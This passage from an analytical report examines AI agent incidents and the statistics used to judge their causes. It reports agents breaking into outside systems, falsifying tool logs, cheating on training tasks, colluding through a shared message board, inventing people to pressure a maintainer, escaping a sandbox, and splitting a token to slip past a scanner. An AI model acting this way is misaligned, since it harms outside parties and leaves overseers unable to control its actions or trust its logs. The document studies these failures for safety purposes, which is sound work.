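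Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion, partly because the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because their instructions said they would fail if they got the flag in any unintended way. They also inferred from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would read their logs to check. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI's version did not check the logs, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

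The agents' false belief that their task was impossible probably contributed to the attack. It gave them a reason to keep working on a problem they had already solved and to find out how they were being scored. It also makes stealing answers an odd motive, since agents that already had the flag and thought the task impossible would gain little from someone else's solution.

The researchers also had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' logs. When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or logs for about 30. Because most agents had both interests, only the main-motive labels help distinguish between the explanations. The researchers say the main motive was often ambiguous, and they didn't check the labels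 carefully.

Agents that joined in a rush may also have had different motives from the few that started the attack. The search for credentials seems to have begun with an agent that was looking for another model's logs from a similar benchmark. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for earlier agents' logs for its exact task. In either case, the goal could have been to find a solution, clues about the scorer, or anything useful.

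OpenAI had access to at least as much reasoning text as the outside team but described the agents' aim differently. Even a nearly complete log can leave the motive unclear if the same action serves two purposes. To test the motive, an investigator could rerun agents from just before they joined the attack, give one batch the scorer's code and another the solutions they were looking for, and see which batch joined less often than in placebo reruns. The result would affect the remedy, because locking away solutions would do little to stop agents that are mainly trying to learn how they will be scored.

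### What the 93 percent figure can support

The evidence for impossible tasks is that agents discussed a disproportionate number of them. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

If the 93 percent counts distinct tasks, we can compare how likely each kind was to come up:

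(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was then about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. At most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks can have appeared, since otherwise the unsolved ones couldn't make up 93 percent of the tasks on the board. If the figure counts mentions instead, it is less impressive, because agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, and a few teams that mentioned their task often could account for much of it.

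A ratio of 47 is a strong association, but it does not establish cause, because nobody gave the same agents solvable tasks to see whether they would leave the board alone. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps running and has more time to discover the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Impossible tasks may therefore have mattered partly because they made runs longer. If so, a strict limit on run length might have prevented much of the trouble without any change to the tasks.

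The label is also imperfect, because a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is more than the 22 percent of tasks that nobody has solved. One possible reason for the difference is that models got some flags by other routes.

The reasoning text is more direct evidence that impossible tasks played a causal role. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The quotation includes two of OpenAI's factors, though reasoning text can leave out other influences.

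About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. We cannot tell from this whether the model was more likely to attack than Sol, because we do not know how many agents OpenAI had launched on each.

### A hundredfold drop with two changes at once

OpenAI ran one experiment, using a test it built after the attack to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt used in its products instead of the simpler prompts used to evaluate research models.

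The probability of necessity is at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a break-in under the research and production settings. If p₀ is less than a hundredth of p₁, this lower limit is above 0.99, so when a model broke into a system under the research settings, there was at least a 99 percent chance that it would not have done so under the production settings. This is much stronger evidence than a count of tasks on a message board.

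But the experiment changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. A single sentence telling the model to stay within bounds might have been enough. OpenAI could find out by testing each change alone as well as both together. It calls the results preliminary. It also describes the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

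It is also uncertain how well the result applies to July. The research model may respond differently from whichever model OpenAI tested. The attack grew because agents reacted to one another's discoveries, so a hundredfold drop for each agent would not necessarily make an attack a hundred times less likely. The attack might never have started with fewer agents posting discoveries, but a single posted credential could have been enough to draw in the others.

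### Training and the decision to continue

OpenAI has examples of rewarded cheating that only it could have found. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also searched the reasoning text from training and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

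These examples show that training sometimes rewarded the kind of behavior seen in July, and OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it. They don't show how much of the attack those rewards explain, because the model was also becoming more capable as training went on, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat. To measure the effect of those rewards, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewarding cheating and compare the two, which would be expensive.

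Some of OpenAI's own decisions also pass the but-for test. On 27 June, its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the server, fixed the weakness the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack came from runs that started after testing resumed.

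If OpenAI had kept the tests on hold, these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. In Leveson's terms, control was missing in how OpenAI managed the tests and responded to early signals, and neither team examined this in depth.

### Logs that agents had falsified

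Many agents looked for ways to change their logs because they believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 logs, about 7 percent of their collection, in which an agent had falsified the record of a tool call. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since their search missed some cases they knew about.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the outside team read. But Wijk and colleagues suspect that a scorer of the kind the agents imagined would have used logs like the ones the team read. OpenAI could resolve this by showing what its graders' log contains at the same step in one of the 96 cases.

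Until then, investigators should separate what the agent saw from what its commands did, even though a log normally records the two together. The falsified entries are good evidence only of what the agent saw, because they still show what came back to the model. A replay that returns saved tool results would reproduce the false entry, and an investigator would notice the problem only if she ran the command again or compared the log with a record that the agent couldn't reach.

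The researchers can't rule out falsification too skillful to detect. They think it unlikely because they would expect to find cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery, and they found none. The falsification they did find also required preparations visible in the log.

Evidence from outside the logs supports the main conclusion, that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and that OpenAI's server appeared in its own investigation. The agents would have had to falsify two companies' records to create that match.

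### The dispute over access

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove material, and could decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Critics also objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the use of Sol to judge agents, some of which were copies of Sol. One proposed remedy was a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of a transport accident board. Companies would have to let this body in after a serious incident.

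Wijk and colleagues answer part of this in their report. They write that they knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming, twice invited them back when their data proved too narrow, and removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they mark in the text.

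The defense is reasonable, since the alternative in July was probably no outside investigation. Findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the falsified logs, are more credible because they survived its review. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people deserves more caution, because both the terms of access and the bias of the analyzing model would push the researchers toward it.

Shortly before the investigation, METR had called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. METR said the researchers should ask what motives lay behind the behavior, whether particular training runs had reinforced it and whether the developer's remedies would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data.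 The most thorough investigations would also retrain a model without parts of its data to see what changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind. The researchers read nearly complete logs and questioned staff, but they couldn't search the training data or run the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run the model either, because the company had encrypted it and locked it away after the attack. Since the model is in storage, reruns that could tell its motives apart may still be possible.

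## How public reports distort the mix of causes

Most people know about agent incidents only from public reports, which cover a small and unusual part of what happens. The Replit deletion became famous through Lemkin's posts, which quoted the agent's own account of its misconduct. If the same agent had emptied the database of a hobbyist who started again without posting about it, nobody else would have heard. Some causes are much more likely than others to produce a story that people repeat, so public reports are a poor guide to what usually causes incidents.

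### From the event to a database

An incident typically passes through several stages before researchers can count it, and each stage removes some kinds of incident more than others.

| Stage | What tends to drop out |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody notices the harm | Slow or silent damage, such as a wrong tax rate in one invoice template |
| Somebody attributes it to an agent | Cases in which several people and programs changed the same files, or the logs have expired |
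| Somebody posts about it | Mistakes that embarrass the author, and anything that an employer treats as confidential |
| The post spreads | Complicated accounts, and posts by people with few followers |
| The press covers it | The tenth case of a familiar kind, and cases outside the English-speaking world |
| A database includes it | Cases that fail the database's rules or that its collectors never find |

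Some incidents skip stages, for example when a company discloses one itself, though vendors often have reasons to stay silent.

The second stage can also add cases that don't belong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two. In one of those two, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

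### Why disobedience spreads

Readers can understand a post about an agent that ignored a direct order without any technical explanation. If the user then asks the agent why it did so, it will probably write a confession, which is easy to screenshot, share and quote. Having an audience also helps a post spread. Lemkin was well known among people who run software companies, many of whom were thinking about using the same kind of tool.

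Incidents with other causes make worse stories. If an agent gradually corrupts a customer list, there is no single moment to describe. If a credential was too broad because the hosting company's menu hid the narrower option, explaining the incident takes several paragraphs, and readers will disagree about whose fault it was. A user who pasted the production password into the request would be posting about his own mistake.

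*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of posts on X, gives some evidence that people share incidents unevenly. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, judged 895 posts credible. Of these, 112 were about one incident, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she told it to stop. Six other users reported that Claude had deleted their data, including a downloads folder and a set of user accounts, and each of those incidents accounted for only one post. The comparison doesn't show why the email story spread, since the disobedience, the user's prominence and luck could all have contributed.

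### The reporting-probability model

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident of a given kind enters a given record. Suppose that each incident has one main cause and that the record names it correctly. Then

share of the record due to cause i = tᵢrᵢ / (t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ)

Here tᵢ is the cause's true share of all incidents, and rᵢ is the probability that an incident with that cause is reported. If every rᵢ is the same, they cancel out and the record has the right mix, however few incidents it contains.

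The numbers in the next example are invented. Each percentage in the first table is the chance that an incident passes that stage if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Main cause | Noticed | Attributed to an agent | Posted | Covered and listed | Reporting probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent misread a vague request | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Credential was too broad | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
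| Agent disobeyed a clear order | 100% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

At each stage, an incident caused by disobedience is at most five times as likely to get through as one caused by misreading, but across all the stages these ratios multiply to 40.

| Main cause | Incidents | True share | Expected number in the record | Share of the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent misread a vague request | 700 | 70% | 3.5 | 21.9% |
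| Credential was too broad | 250 | 25% | 2.5 | 15.6% |
| Agent disobeyed a clear order | 50 | 5% | 10 | 62.5% |

Disobedience is the rarest cause of incidents, but it accounts for 62.5 percent of the record. Collecting for longer wouldn't correct this, because the share would be the same after 10,000 incidents, when the record would have about 160 entries.

The record can also show a trend when the incidents themselves haven't changed. If journalists lose interest in disobedient agents, and the probability that an incident with that cause is reported falls from 20 to 5 percent, disobedience's share of the record drops to 29 percent. A reader might conclude that developers had made their agents more obedient.

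### How the databases collect and label cases

Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the first held 1,460 incidents, and the second 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both cover AI of all kinds, including self-driving cars and faked videos, so agents make up only part of either total. The totals differ so much at least partly because the two collections work differently.

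In the early days of the AI Incident Database, collectors ran keyword searches on Google and opened the links that looked relevant on the first three pages of results, according to the database's history. Anyone can now submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event with actual or narrowly avoided harm. Editors also apply a rough but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. To establish a new incident, they prefer official documents and company disclosures, followed by independent reporting. A victim's own social media post is the last of four choices, used when it is the only direct evidence.

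The database records allegations without deciding whether every claim is true. Its four core fields name the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but not the cause. Anyone counting causes has to infer them from a description of about 500 characters and the attached reports. These seldom include an agent's reasoning text or other sensitive material, which is one reason Ezell and colleagues consider such databases poorly suited to identifying causes.

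The OECD's monitor is largely automatic and works only from news. A commercial service groups news articles into events, and OpenAI language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model then writes a summary and assigns labels using three articles, selected according to their publishers' reputation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the summary and labels are produced when the entry is created, and the software adds further articles for only four days. It will probably treat a later article as a separate event. The OECD doesn't check the articles' accuracy, and a correction published a week later may never reach the original entry.

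The OECD entry on the Replit deletion includes an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data. The articles that the model used probably emphasized the loss. The four-day limit probably isn't the reason for the error, since Lemkin announced the recovery about a day after the deletion, before much of the press coverage. The explanation also attributes the harm directly to the AI system's malfunction and doesn't mention that Replit apps kept development and live data in one database. Anybody counting causes from the entry would therefore count the agent's failure to follow instructions but miss the shared database, which is the contributing factor with the best public evidence.

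A single entry can also cover many incidents. When the press reported on the study of posts on X, the monitor created one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for nearly 700 cases. In a count of entries, it has the same weight as an entry for one deleted database.

Coverage also depends on who built the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. The OECD treats its own data as a measure of attention in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of media coverage is rising, falling or intermittent.

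### Agent misbehavior in posts on X

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs looked for cases of scheming that the press misses. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. The search also included related behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chat. The search words included "rogue", "without permission", "terrifying" and "skynet". A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5. In a test on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each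 other.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to the plotting library Matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

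The study shows that disobedience and deception occur outside laboratories, and that the AI Incident Database contains only a small fraction of the cases that people post about. But it can't be used to estimate how often either one causes incidents compared with other factors, because it excluded those other factors by design. The scoring instructions required the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which would score below 5, and to give a 0 to any post without a transcript. Screenshots of chats rarely show causes such as a missing confirmation step or a credential with too much access.

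Even the cases that passed may have ordinary causes. The researchers write that agents misunderstanding their instructions might explain the worst data losses better than scheming does.

The study's most widely reported result is that counted incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first model increased by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3. The rise in incidents is too large to be random variation, and a general increase in complaints about AI doesn't fully explain it.

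It doesn't follow that agents became worse. The number of reported incidents is a product of three quantities:

reported incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × reporting probability

If people ran three times as many agents and became 1.63 times as likely to post a convincing screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise by a factor of 4.9 with no change in the agents' behavior. Several popular agent products came out during those months, so use may well have grown a lot. A widely shared story might also encourage other users to post their own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because they don't know how many runs ended without trouble. Comparing the count with the number of negative posts doesn't solve this, since people can complain about AI without giving an agent access to their files.

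The count also depends on when people posted. The July 2025 Replit deletion happened three months before the study period, yet it appears to count twice, once through a post in October and once through a later report in December. The researchers split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents. One of these was a roundup of several agents' failures, and another was a follow-up to an incident already on the list. Five entries hardly affect a total of 698, but deciding which posts describe the same event is hard, even for people who check by hand.

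### Bounds from assumed reporting ratios

If we knew the reporting probabilities, we could undo the distortion by dividing each cause's share of the record by its reporting probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. Nobody knows them, but the correction requires only their ratios, and an analyst may be willing to say how much more likely one kind of incident is to be reported than the rest.

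The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning a cause's share divided by the share of everything else:

true odds = odds in the record / k

Here k is the reporting probability for this cause divided by the average reporting probability for all other incidents. In the invented record, the odds for disobedience are 62.5/37.5, or about 1.67. An analyst who believes that k lies between 5 and 40 would calculate true odds between 0.33 and 0.042, and so would estimate that disobedience causes between 4 and 25 percent of incidents. In the example, k is about 32 and the true share is 5 percent.

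The range is wide, but it rules out the 62.5 percent that a simple count suggests. The odds in the record also show how much bias would overturn a claim. If k exceeds 1.67, disobedience is no longer the main cause of most incidents, and only a mild preference for dramatic stories would be needed to push k that high.

Some claims are less sensitive to reporting bias. Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 72 caused harm in the real world, and 62 of these involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with a live site. The odds are 62/10, or 6.2, so incidents without an attacker would be a minority in reality only if they were more than 6.2 times as likely to enter the record as incidents with one. If this ratio, k, is between 0.5 and 5, their true share is between about 55 and 93 percent,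 leaving aside the uncertainty from having only 72 cases. A k above 6.2 isn't impossible, since a competent thief tries to keep the victim from noticing the theft.

This correction assumes that the causes in the record are labelled correctly, but the labels depend on the rule used to assign them. When a report listed several causes, Wang and colleagues recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database therefore counts as choosing a wrong target, even if other conditions made the mistake possible.

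They also tested many of the named causes by recreating an incident with and without the blamed hazard. In their version of the Replit case, current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 runs without one. This supports the claim that a shared database can produce such a loss. But the models wiped the data by running a test suite, while Lemkin's agent attributed the loss to a different command. Replications also can't show how common a cause is among unreported incidents.

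A record with different filters can help an analyst choose a range for k. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started from 16,586 problems that users had reported on GitHub and confirmed 547 as safety issues. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, but 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so that part of the list mainly reflects which developer publishes such reports.

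Logs of ordinary work are more informative. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The most common problem, found in 38 percent of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction. Disobedience is therefore more common than in the invented example, but most of it was trivial, such as not reusing an existing to-do list. In about 90 percent of all episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust.

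From these logs, Tang and colleagues could count only what developers noticed and complained about in writing, so unnoticed damage is missing from their data, as it is from press reports.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases nobody recorded. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch presumably contains about half the fish in the lake.

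For incidents, two databases take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two databases contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m incidents appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if database A lists 60 deletions by agents, database B lists 50, and 30 are in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the databases list 80 different deletions, so they would have missed about 20.

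The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. That is false for databases that rely on the press. Suppose there were 1,000 deletions and journalists covered 100 of them. Database A found 60 of the covered cases, and B, working separately, found 50. About 30 would be in both by chance, so the estimate is again 100. That matches the number of deletions the press covered, but it is only a tenth of the number that occurred.

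Applying the method to each cause separately doesn't help either, because it would recover the mix of causes in the press coverage. In the invented example, disobedience would still account for 62.5 percent.

The real databases have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, and the OECD's monitor relies on them entirely. The databases may also copy from one another, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate further.

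An analyst would do better with lists that collect incidents in different ways, such as a hosting company's support requests and an anonymous survey of its customers. Severe losses would still be more likely to appear in both, so the estimate would probably remain too low, though by less.

Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If the analyst recognizes only 20 of the 30 shared cases because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. So a capture–recapture figure is a reasonable lower limit only if she has matched the cases carefully and has no reason to think that being in one list keeps an incident out of the other. The second condition would fail if a company settled privately with customers who contacted support and required them to stay silent.

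## Failure rates from benchmarks and from developers' monitoring

Researchers who run a benchmark can calculate a failure rate because they start every run themselves and check how each one ended. A developer that monitors its agents can do the same, because it can count the uneventful sessions along with the harmful ones. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from press reports, even with capture–recapture, which estimates how many incidents the lists missed but not how many runs ended without trouble.

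A benchmark's failure rate may not apply elsewhere, because its designers choose the tasks and permissions and usually simulate the users. In the invented case, the agent deletes the production database in 30 percent of reruns with the exposed credential. But every rerun starts with a failed login and a powerful credential in a script, so the reruns don't measure how common those conditions are. If one real run in 1,000 meets them, they lead to a deletion in 3 of every 10,000 runs. Monitoring covers real work, but a developer sees only the behavior its detector recognizes in the data it is allowed to examine.

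### What ActBench's authors built

An attacker can trick an agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. The benchmark ActBench tests this with 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version containing an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wanted to know whether successful attacks arrive through service responses or local material. A service response is text that an online service returns to the agent, such as an email. Local material is files, stored memory and tool descriptions. The two researchers could sort 266 of the 300 pairs by route.

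| | Service responses | Local material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |

ActBench placed the attack in a service response in 84.6 percent of the sorted pairs, and service responses carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks. The counts above therefore give almost equal success rates for attacks in service responses and attacks elsewhere, so the 84.9 percent share is not by itself a good reason to guard service responses first.

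Pakhomov and Nijkamp also compared the odds of success, allowing for the method of attack and the kind of unsafe behavior. The odds were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for the local route, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Since the interval includes 1, either route could be the more dangerous. ActBench is badly suited to this comparison, so the result isn't evidence that the routes are equally dangerous. Only one method of attack appears with both routes, and it has 195 service pairs but only 12 local ones.

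The order reverses if an analyst counts only the runs in which she can find the moment the agent read the planted text, which is reasonable because an attack can't work before then. Attacks then succeed in 58 percent of the service runs and 66 percent of the local ones. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could find that moment in 97 percent of service runs and only 69 percent of local runs. The agent still did something unsafe in about a third of the excluded local runs. The higher rate for local material may therefore partly reflect which runs they could trace.

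They declared the whole measurement impossible to evaluate because they had merged three small groups of tasks into one. That left only two routes to rank, so the top two would always account for 100 percent of successful attacks.

The same thing can happen with any benchmark, because a cause's share of the failures grows with the number of runs devoted to it. The number of runs distorts the mix of causes just as the probability of being reported does in press coverage, so a benchmark's leading cause may simply be the one with the most tasks. If ActBench had the same number of runs for each route and each route kept its current success rate, 51 percent of the successful attacks would come through service responses, instead of 85 percent.

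Comparing failure rates instead of shares removes this distortion, but the rates also depend on the benchmark's design. On the harmless versions of the same tasks, agents failed in 13.5 percent of service runs and 8.8 percent of local ones, so the two sets of tasks may differ in more than the route of the attack. To estimate the mix of causes in real use, an analyst would also have to multiply each rate by how often agents meet that situation at work, which she can't learn from the benchmark.

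### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

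AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 actions against real people or organizations on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

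The overall rate is 10 in 122, or about 8 percent of runs. It is an average over the models that AISI happened to test, and it would have been about 21 percent with Mythos 5 alone and 3 percent with Sol alone. It also belongs to these conditions:

- The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task.
- The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.
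- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people.
- AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened.

Few people who use a coding agent at work do so under these conditions, so the 8 percent isn't an estimate of how often their agents attack strangers. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

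The faulty prompts may have contributed to this behavior, as impossible tasks seem to have done in the Hugging Face attack. AISI reports that some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. To measure the effect of the prompts, an analyst would compare how often agents went out of scope with faulty and correct prompts.

The ten runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. One agent's actions may therefore have raised the count in several runs, and a standard confidence interval around 8 percent would be too narrow. The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate, because one agent took most of them in a sustained effort.

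AISI decided what to publish about its own failure, although it has notified GitHub and plans an outside review by METR. Its count should be fairly complete for these 122 runs, since it searched them all. It is now auditing earlier tests, where similar behavior may not have triggered an alert.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers agents that AI companies use internally. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

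The 44 incidents don't give a failure rate, because there is no total number of runs to divide them by. METR took 24 from public documents that a language model had searched for cases, companies supplied two anonymously, and 18 come from METR's own tests of what the models can do. METR could count its runs in those tests, but the 18 still don't give a rate, because it found more than 100 cheating solutions and listed only those that looked most interesting in a quick review.

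The list leaves out honest mistakes by definition, so it can't show whether agents do more damage by misunderstanding their users or by defying them. The developers decided what to disclose in 26 of the 44 cases, and METR chose the rest. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That is true of the incidents on the list, but an agent that had erased its traces would probably not be on it, so the list can't show that agents rarely succeed at this. The severity scores also deserve some caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the incidents and was the agent in seven.

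### OpenAI's long-running model

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways OpenAI's evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the model was working on a public competition whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, then got out and submitted the results. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the escape.

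A developer's count of incidents also depends on how it detects them. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's request because it contained an access token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them again when the program ran. A monitor that examines one action at a time can easily miss this, so OpenAI built one that reads the whole trajectory. An analyst comparing counts from before and after that change could see a rise in bad behavior even if the model's behavior had stayed the same.

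OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. But somebody had already noticed all of these cases, so the result tells us little about behavior that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of runs, which we would need to calculate a rate.

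OpenAI did report a denominator for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. It ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. If both models did the same tasks, the mix of tasks can't explain the difference, but the detector might. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, which reports the company's safety tests, that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased relative to Sol, which roughly means that an observer has more trouble telling what the model is doing. If a monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior and 40 percent of Astra's (these numbers are invented), Astra could misbehave just as often as Sol and receive half as many flags.

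OpenAI has also added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools, so it could publish how many flags it gets per thousand real runs. That rate would be much more useful than a ratio between two models.

### Anthropic's figures on Claude Code

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples: deleting remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent took more initiative than the user intended in trying to help.

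In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, replaces the user in approving risky actions. Anthropic tested it on 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The classifier missed 17 percent of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls. The ratio of 52 to 10,000 is not the rate of overeager actions, because Anthropic collected the 52 separately, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

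People notice only some dangerous actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a collection that depends partly on refusals probably contains too few dangerous actions that occur late in long sessions or look harmless.

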